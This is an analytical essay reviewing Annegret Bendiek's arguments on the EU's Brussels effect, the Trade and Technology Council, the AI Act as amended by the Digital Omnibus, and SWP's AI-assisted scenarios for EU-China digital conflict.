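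They use political capital to distinguish the Brussels effect from two similar ones.

| Effect | Source of influence | Who adapts | How the rules come about, according to Bendiek and Stürzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California effect (David Vogel, 1995) | Access to the largest state market in the US | Other US states | Democrats have controlled the legislature and the governorship since 2011; state law must respect federal law |
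| Brussels effect (Anu Bradford, 2012) | Access to the EU market and, for Bendiek and Stürzer, political capital | Companies worldwide and foreign legislators, even in larger economies | 27 states and the EU institutions reach a compromise |
| Beijing effect (Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, 2021) | Supply of Chinese technology and know-how | Mainly developing countries that depend on China | The Communist Party can pass or change laws quickly and with little public debate |

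The contrast with Beijing is convincing, because a country that needs a Chinese network is in a different position from a company that wants European customers. The contrast with California is weaker, because a car manufacturer cares whether an emissions rule will last, not how many parties voted for it, and a state that one party has governed for over a decade can also make lasting rules.

### Four cases from the Trade and Technology Council

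Bendiek and Stürzer tested their argument on four subjects from the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC). The Commission proposed this forum in 2020, and it first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021, after Joe Biden became president.

The first subject was Huawei, the Chinese supplier of 5G mobile networks. The United States had threatened to stop sharing intelligence with countries that used its equipment. In January 2020 the EU agreed on a "toolbox" that recommended strict controls and, if necessary, excluding high-risk suppliers. Bendiek and Stürzer interpreted it as a show of unity, although it was not binding and some governments applied only parts of it. Under the toolbox, each government could decide whether to exclude Huawei, and Sweden chose to do so.

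Six years later the EU was still trying to turn the recommendation into an obligation, so the toolbox had evidently not produced the unity that political capital requires. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a 2026 revision of the Cybersecurity Act with a binding timeline for removing such suppliers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says telecoms companies have resisted because of the cost.

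Bendiek and Stürzer cite a plan by the American chipmaker Intel to invest up to €80 billion in the EU over ten years. They treat it as a success of European credibility in the Huawei case and as a sign of dependence on foreign companies in the semiconductor case. They do not show that EU rules influenced Intel's decision, and public money for chip factories is a simpler explanation. They also concede that the EU lacks the leverage to shape the semiconductor supply chain as it wishes. In July 2025 Intel announced that it would not build its planned factories in Germany and Poland. A year later the EU Institute for Security Studies and the French think tank Institut Montaigne warned that Europe's chip sector faced a bleak future because of Chinese export controls and growing dependence on US technology, as The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe’s chip sector facing a bleak future*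 (2026) reports.

The DSA and DMA support their argument better. The Commission published its drafts first, so American companies and officials had to respond to a European text. US officials complained that the definition of a gatekeeper singled out American companies, and warned that users might download malicious software from unvetted app stores. Microsoft accepted the rules in principle and asked for guidance on how to comply. The EU had clearly set the agenda, but agreement among its members may not have been the reason, because the lobbying began while they were still negotiating.

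Data protection provides both a success and a failure. After the Court of Justice restricted data transfers in July 2020, executives at the company now called Meta threatened to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe, which brought in a quarter of its revenue, but they soon backed down. The same judgment struck down Privacy Shield, the successor to Safe Harbour, and by the end of 2022 there was still no replacement. Bendiek and Stürzer blame a lack of agreement within the EU, which left the Commission without a credible mandate. They regard this failure as indirect proof of their theory.

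The main obstacle, however, was American surveillance law, which no compromise among Europeans could change. In her 2021 statement, Bendiek reports the view of Max Schrems, the complainant in both cases, that no solution was possible while US surveillance law undermined the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In October 2022, President Biden ordered new safeguards for intelligence gathering, a concession that made the EU-US Data Privacy Framework possible in 2023. The framework made transfers legal, but US laws can still compel American companies to hand over data, as the Italian institute IAI points out.

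The four cases cannot show whether political capital adds anything to market size, because the EU had the same large market in all of them. The authors also count too many outcomes as support for their theory. They treat agreement as a source of political capital, open disputes over the DMA as evidence of transparency and legitimacy, and the lack of agreement on data transfers as a contrasting case that confirms the theory. A better test would compare rules that matter equally to foreign companies but had very different levels of support among member states.

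The TTC did not last as Bendiek and Stürzer had hoped, though they had acknowledged that the EU was benefiting from a US administration that wanted to cooperate. By January 2025 many observers thought the forum had lost momentum. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, expected it to end under Donald Trump's second presidency (*If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, Competition Policy International, 2025).

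### Can the Brussels effect last?

Bradford's conditions can change, and opponents of EU rules can try to change them. In *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy*, the Finnish researcher Matti Ylönen considers only market size and the immobility of consumers to be practically beyond outside influence. Companies can weaken the EU's regulatory capacity by flooding officials with misleading information or hiring them away, and they can soften strict rules through lawsuits. Foreign governments can use trade policy to make it worthwhile for companies to treat Europe differently from other markets.

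Ylönen also questions an example used by Bendiek and Stürzer, who saw the Brussels effect when Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft called for a US privacy law similar to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ylönen argues that companies often lobby for rules that look European while trying to weaken their content, and that this happened with the GDPR. If so, the companies' support shows that the EU had supplied the model, but not that the GDPR's level of protection would spread.

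Conflicting rules elsewhere also limit the Brussels effect, because a company can apply the EU standard everywhere only if other powers do not demand something incompatible. Even if all 27 member states agree, they cannot remove a conflicting US or Chinese law. Laura Meyer (2026), in *Regulatory Power Beyond the Brussels Effect*, credits the political scientist Alasdair Young with showing that the EU's success depends on what other powers want and how strong they are.

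Meyer finds another kind of influence in such conflicts. When EU law restricts data transfers to countries with weaker protection, customers want to store their data in Europe, and cloud companies build data centres there. She calls this a "pull-in effect". The EU gains more infrastructure on its own territory, but not full control over it, since an American owner remains subject to American law.

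Meyers argues that Europe's slow growth has not ended the Brussels effect. He thinks a market's influence depends on how much it imports, and the EU accounts for about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, more than any other market. A manufacturer that dislikes EU rules can sell its goods elsewhere, but an online service usually reaches the whole world already, so it would only lose revenue by leaving Europe.

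He is less confident about products that companies can vary by region. After EU rulings, Microsoft offered a version of Windows without its media player and Google changed how it listed comparison shopping sites, but only in Europe. Apple withheld its AI services from European users. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper may likewise be able to open its app store in Europe and keep it closed elsewhere.

Meyers also gives some independent support to the idea of political capital. He thinks foreign governments copy EU laws partly because these laws are adaptable, having to work in 27 countries with different legal systems and levels of development. This adaptability differs somewhat from the credibility that Bendiek and Stürzer have in mind, but both result from compromise. However, Bendiek and Stürzer urge the EU to use the Brussels effect deliberately, whereas Meyers regards it as a by-product of good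 laws and fears that lawmakers who pursue it as a goal will damage it. The EU has passed over a hundred digital laws in recent years, many of them in haste and with too little thought for how they fit together.

### Enforcement under American pressure

The Trump administration regards the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act as trade barriers. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Get over your X*, the administration has threatened tariffs and promised tariff relief to press the EU to weaken its digital rules. Burwell and Propp (2026) observe in *Digital sovereignty* that the immediate effect has been to speed up Europe's efforts to reduce its dependence on Silicon Valley.

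Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly held back a fine of more than a billion euros against Google, apparently to avoid American retaliation. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, criticised her in Tagesspiegel Background's *Von der Leyen's DMA policy jeopardizes Europe's sovereignty*. But on 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA despite the prospect of new US tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The fine was well under 1 per cent of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that further fines seemed unlikely because regulators praised Google's progress.

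The episode suggests a limit to political capital that Bendiek and Stürzer did not discuss. The compromise among 27 states protects the text of a law, but the Commission decides when and how severely to enforce it, so a foreign government can press for leniency without reopening the compromise. Even so, an adopted law seems to offer some protection against foreign pressure. The Commission dropped a proposed EU-wide digital tax after Washington complained, CEPA reports, whereas it did eventually enforce the DMA. The comparison is only suggestive, because EU tax laws need unanimity and the digital tax would have been difficult to pass anyway.

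Bendiek's SWP colleagues Alexandra Paulus and Daniel Voelsen start from Europe's dependence on US technology rather than its market power. In a chapter of Lippert and Mair's *With, Without, Against Washington* (2026), they examine how the United States could use this dependence to put pressure on Europe. In one scenario, Washington demands that Europe accept its terms on Ukraine and Greenland. German authorities then lose access to cloud-based office software, and carmakers have to cut production. In a second, less likely scenario, US companies withhold security updates while US Cyber Command exploits the resulting gaps. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but according to ECFR, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court has already lost access to US digital services after American sanctions.

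Bendiek and Stürzer described a balanced dependence, in which Europe needs American technology and American companies need European customers. Paulus and Voelsen think the balance no longer holds because the large technology companies have an implicit pact with Trump, who rewards their loyalty with deregulation at home and support abroad. A government willing to let its companies take losses can also cut off a service much faster than Europe can replace it. The power Paulus and Voelsen describe comes from supplying technology that others depend on, and Bendiek and Stürzer had associated that kind of power with Beijing.

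Paulus and Voelsen recommend larger cybersecurity budgets and rehearsals for working without digital systems. They also want the EU to prepare countermeasures, from a digital tax and limits on American streaming services to export controls on chipmaking equipment. In an open confrontation, they would consider nationalising US data centres in Europe. In 2021 Bendiek warned against using digital policy to shift the "balance of harm" towards opponents, which she thought had already proved disastrous in European politics. As in 2017, she preferred interdependence, above all with other large democracies.

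Her warning is somewhat less persuasive now that the largest of those democracies is the likely source of the harm, but she is still right about a drawback of retaliation. Companies adopt EU rules to keep their access to the European market. If the EU shut them out over their government's conduct, they would have much less reason to comply.

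## The AI Act and Europe's place in the AI competition

In April 2025, SWP listed Bendiek's specialisms as digital geopolitics and the EU's cyber diplomacy, cybersecurity regulation and cyber defence, but not AI. She makes her main argument about AI in a paper with Tobias Scholz, published in German in 2025 and in English in April 2026. It compares how the EU and India, which both depend on American and Chinese technology, try to regain control. Bendiek and Scholz expect the AI Act to help Europe a good deal.

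### Managing dependence in the EU and India

Bendiek and Scholz call the EU's approach "strategic dependency management". The EU keeps its market open to foreign technology but sets conditions for suppliers, restrains dominant companies and looks for new partners where it relies too heavily on one country. They trace the idea to Bendiek's essay *No New Cold War* (2018), in which she repeated her 2017 case for close ties over autonomy and warned that Europe's pursuit of autonomy could revive old confrontations and arms races. In the later text, she and Scholz also treat close ties as a risk that the EU has to limit.

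India acts earlier than the EU and for reasons of national security. After deadly clashes on its border with China in May 2020, the government decided that telecoms suppliers needed clearance as "trusted" before they could help build 5G networks. Of the companies that applied, only Huawei and ZTE, both Chinese, were not cleared. India also banned more than 200 Chinese apps in 2020, including TikTok and WeChat, and blocked Chinese apps again in 2025. The executive made these decisions largely on its own. The EU tends to reduce a dependency after it has become a problem, and it has to reconcile any exclusion with single-market law, which in principle treats all suppliers alike.

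The contrast is clear for telecoms but weaker elsewhere. The EU Chips Act is an attempt to act in advance, meant to mobilise more than €43 billion and raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10 to 20 per cent by 2030. The planned revision of the Cybersecurity Act would also bring the EU closer to Indian practice by setting a binding timeline for removing high-risk telecoms suppliers. Bendiek and Scholz themselves say that, despite its bans, India still needs Chinese components and raw materials and is becoming highly dependent on both China and the United States for hardware and AI. A government can easily block an app if users have another one to turn to, but foreign chips and AI models are much harder to replace.

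The AI Act only partly fits this comparison. It requires companies to make high-risk systems safe before selling them, so it is hardly a remedy after the fact. But its requirements depend on what a system does, not where it comes from, which is typical of the market law that Bendiek and Scholz describe.

### From strict rules to influence

Bendiek and Scholz base their case for the Act on the significant lead that the United States and China have in AI. Europe cannot match them, they argue, but it can promote AI and regulate it at the same time. They expect that companies everywhere will have to adapt their products to EU standards or lose 450 million potential customers. Strict standards should also become a competitive advantage, because users and businesses prefer AI they can trust. In this way, Bendiek and Scholz write, the EU is "exporting" transparency, non-discrimination and human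 oversight.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, are legal but must meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems have lighter transparency obligations, and the Act sets no rules for most other AI.

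Few would dispute that Europe is behind in AI. The *Policy Brief on the EU's Digital Dependency* (2026) from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, finds that the EU still depends heavily on the United States and China despite an apparent surplus in digital trade. Bendiek and Scholz give two examples of language models that have gained a foothold in Europe, and one of them is Llama, which belongs to the American company Meta. India is no better placed. It has put about $1 billion into its national AI programme, against the $137 billion that China claims to have invested, and no Indian company has built a model that can compete with ChatGPT or China's DeepSeek. Europe can still regulate AI if it buys most of it abroad, but its influence then depends on foreign companies wanting to sell there.

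The policy of promoting and regulating AI together has proved harder to carry out. Bendiek and Scholz mention helping developers through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new systems under official supervision. In 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for setting up national sandboxes to August 2027. It also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

### The Act after the Digital Omnibus

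The Digital Omnibus on AI made these changes as part of an EU campaign to simplify its rules for business. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, says the law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

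| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
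| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus exempts machinery from the direct application of the Act, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission can instead add safety requirements for AI under the machinery rules. For products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, it can limit the Act where other EU laws already contain similar requirements. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 also got extra time, until 2 December, to make AI-generated content recognisable.

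Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Bendiek and Scholz expect companies worldwide to align their products with EU standards, but most of these standards do not exist yet.

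The delay also affects the values the EU is said to export. The Act's requirements for human oversight and for checking training data for bias are mainly in the rules for high-risk systems, which companies will not have to meet before December 2027. Of the three values Bendiek and Scholz name, only transparency had much legal force by late 2026.

The Omnibus also poses a problem for Bendiek's theory of political capital. She and Stürzer argued that foreign companies take EU rules seriously because a compromise among 27 states is hard to reopen. The EU reopened the AI Act compromise within two years, and companies that had waited instead of preparing for the high-risk rules got 16 more months to comply.

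How much Brussels gave away is disputed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only bought itself time. She believes the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, so she objects that the original compromise largely survived. If she is right, the theory holds for the substance of the law but not for its timetable, which matters a great deal to a company deciding when to spend money on compliance.

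### Will companies adapt?

Even if the law were stable, companies would have more choices than Bendiek and Scholz allow for. A company can apply EU rules worldwide, make a separate version for Europe, delay a product there or withhold it. Apple withheld its AI services from European users, although it blamed the Digital Markets Act rather than the AI Act. Access to 450 million people is valuable, but the decision also depends on the cost of compliance and how soon the company needs the revenue.

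The choice depends on the kind of AI. A supplier of recruitment software can add human checks for its European customers and leave them out elsewhere. A large language model is much harder to split into regional versions, because a company trains it once, at great expense, and then offers it in many countries. Safety tests that the company carries out to satisfy the EU will therefore tend to benefit users elsewhere too. By Bradford's conditions, the Brussels effect should be strongest for these models.

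Bendiek and Scholz leave the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models out of their main text. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, and the Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations. All providers of such models must meet documentation and transparency requirements. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed such a risk if training had taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Of the Act's rules, these bear most directly on the American and Chinese developers whose lead worries Bendiek and Scholz, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Without them, the case for the Act rests on rules for systems that companies can more easily adapt to each market.

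By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It refers companies instead to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. But the European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, so a developer that follows the code has less legal certainty.

### Does trust pay?

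Bendiek and Scholz support their argument with the California effect. In 2023, Bendiek and Stürzer had distinguished it from the Brussels effect, partly because California had no comparable political capital. The newer argument about AI products depends only on a large market and strict rules, so it is simpler and less vulnerable to the reopening of the Act.

Strict rules do not necessarily help European companies. If American and Chinese developers adapt to the Act, as Bendiek and Scholz expect, their products will be as trustworthy by its standards as European ones. If they do not adapt, European companies may gain customers at home, but the EU will have exported very little of its regulation. European developers could still benefit from knowing the rules earlier and better than their competitors, but that advantage is much smaller than the label "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" suggests.

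Bendiek and Scholz present the preference for trustworthy AI as an assumption. Confirming it would require evidence that customers pay more for systems that meet EU requirements, or switch to them. For high-risk systems, such evidence is hardly possible before the requirements apply and buyers can recognise which products comply. The assumption is most plausible where a mistake has serious consequences for the buyer, as in a hospital. Bendiek and Scholz mention the view that specialised rules could produce European market leaders in health and environmental technology. The assumption is less plausible for a chatbot that people choose because it is free or works better.

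### Export or experiment?

India, the country in their comparison, has not adopted the European model. According to the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation, India has chosen a more flexible and gradual approach, and EU requirements on data protection and AI risk do not fit easily with its law. The EU and India both want independence, but the Jacques Delors Centre's *From Strategy to Implementation. Building an EU–India AI Partnership* (2026) finds that their cooperation on AI remains largely at the level of intent. India barred finance ministry officials from using ChatGPT and DeepSeek in February 2025, but this was a security measure unrelated to the AI Act.

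Laws in South Korea and Colorado are closer parallels. South Korea's, passed in December 2024, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems but has no list of banned practices. Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI in May 2024 and postponed it a year later. Both laws suggest that the idea of regulating AI by risk has spread. They do not show that legislators adopted it because companies had already adapted to EU rules, which is how the Brussels effect is supposed to work.

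An "experimentalist" reading of the Act explains this better. The political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin use the term for a way of governing in which lawmakers set broad goals, let those closer to the problem work out how to reach them, compare the results and revise the rules. Much of the AI Act works this way. It states general requirements, leaves the details to standards bodies and codes of practice, and provides sandboxes for testing. On this reading, an early amendment is not a sign of failure, and other countries would learn from what worked and what failed in Europe rather than adopt a finished law. This also fits Bendiek's view of sovereignty as a process better than talk of exporting rules does.

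The Omnibus supports this reading only in part. The new ban on sexual deepfakes, which followed a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good example of lawmakers learning from experience. But they postponed the high-risk rules before anyone had to apply them, so there were no results to compare. The EU had learned that its standards bodies were slow, but not whether the requirements protect anyone.

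### AI as a research tool

European rules can spread, by export or by example, only if technology still crosses borders. Bendiek had earlier helped develop scenarios in which it often does not. *Beyond hard science* (Bendiek, Godehardt and Schulze 2020) describes how the project on EU-China relations that SWP ran with Deloitte and Viadrina University used AI as a research tool. Nadine Godehardt is a China specialist at SWP, and David Schulze was a researcher there.

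The team asked what conflicts in digital geopolitics might look like in 2035, and how the EU, China and non-state actors could help resolve them. Deloitte's language-processing software searched English-language news articles, research papers, patents and other documents. It drew each text as a point and linked those with overlapping topics, so related themes formed dense clusters. This and other research produced more than 400 possible drivers of conflict. Interviews and discussion reduced them to about 100, which experts rated for influence and uncertainty.

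At a workshop, about 30 experts from Europe and China grouped the most important drivers into five broad uncertainties. They chose a pair, by 18 votes to 2, as the axes of a grid. One was whether Chinese and European systems would integrate or fragment, and the other whether digital networks and products would be resilient or vulnerable to attack.

| Scenario | EU and Chinese systems | Digital networks | The world in 2035 |
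|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie's World | Integrated | Resilient | A joint cybersecurity council builds trust, while Brussels and Beijing compete over standards |
| Collapse of the digital commons | Integrated | Vulnerable | Constant attacks and growing inequality radicalise European politics |
| Cold War 4.0 | Fragmented | Vulnerable | The EU's successor depends on US and Chinese suppliers, and companies do not implement its data rules |
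| Digital trench warfare | Fragmented | Resilient | The US, China and Europe form three closed blocs that are secure but poorer |

The experts considered digital trench warfare the most plausible scenario. It would leave little room for a Brussels effect, because the multinational companies that carry EU rules abroad would practically cease to exist. In the Cold War 4.0 scenario, these companies would survive but disregard EU rules. Only the Sophie's World scenario would offer good conditions for spreading EU rules, and even there China would contest the standards.

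AI contributed less to the scenarios than the project's "AI-based" label suggests. Bendiek and her co-authors report that Deloitte added many drivers from its earlier projects to the list of about 100, and that the choice remained disputed. The software rated the "world history of war" as one of the main drivers of future digital conflict, possibly because the search covered 2018 and 2019, when many articles marked the centenary of the end of the First World War. The researchers could not check how the software reached its results, because the code was secret. Deloitte's *Glimpse into the future* nevertheless presents the tool as a way to avoid the bias of traditional research, while Bendiek and her co-authors warn that algorithms inherit human errors and that a scientific study would need open-source software.

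The grid has a weakness that better software would not fix. Its axes should be independent, but the 2020 paper itself notes that digital systems become more vulnerable as more people and devices connect to them. If so, integration makes resilience harder to achieve, and the grid favours the digital trench warfare scenario over Sophie's World from the start. The stories also depended on who wrote them. In Deloitte's version of Cold War 4.0, China and Europe belong to a multilateral digital alliance and diplomacy offers some hope, while in SWP's version the EU has broken up and mistrust is everywhere.

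In *Preventing digital trench warfare between the EU and China*, Bendiek, Godehardt and colleagues (2019) conclude that Germany and Europe should give their cyber dialogue with China more staff and expertise. The advice is sensible, but the paper's four scenarios give it little support. The three bleak ones assume that diplomacy has failed, so they cannot show that more diplomacy would have changed the outcome. In the fourth, governments cooperate only after cyberattacks on homes, public transport and medical devices have harmed people around the world.
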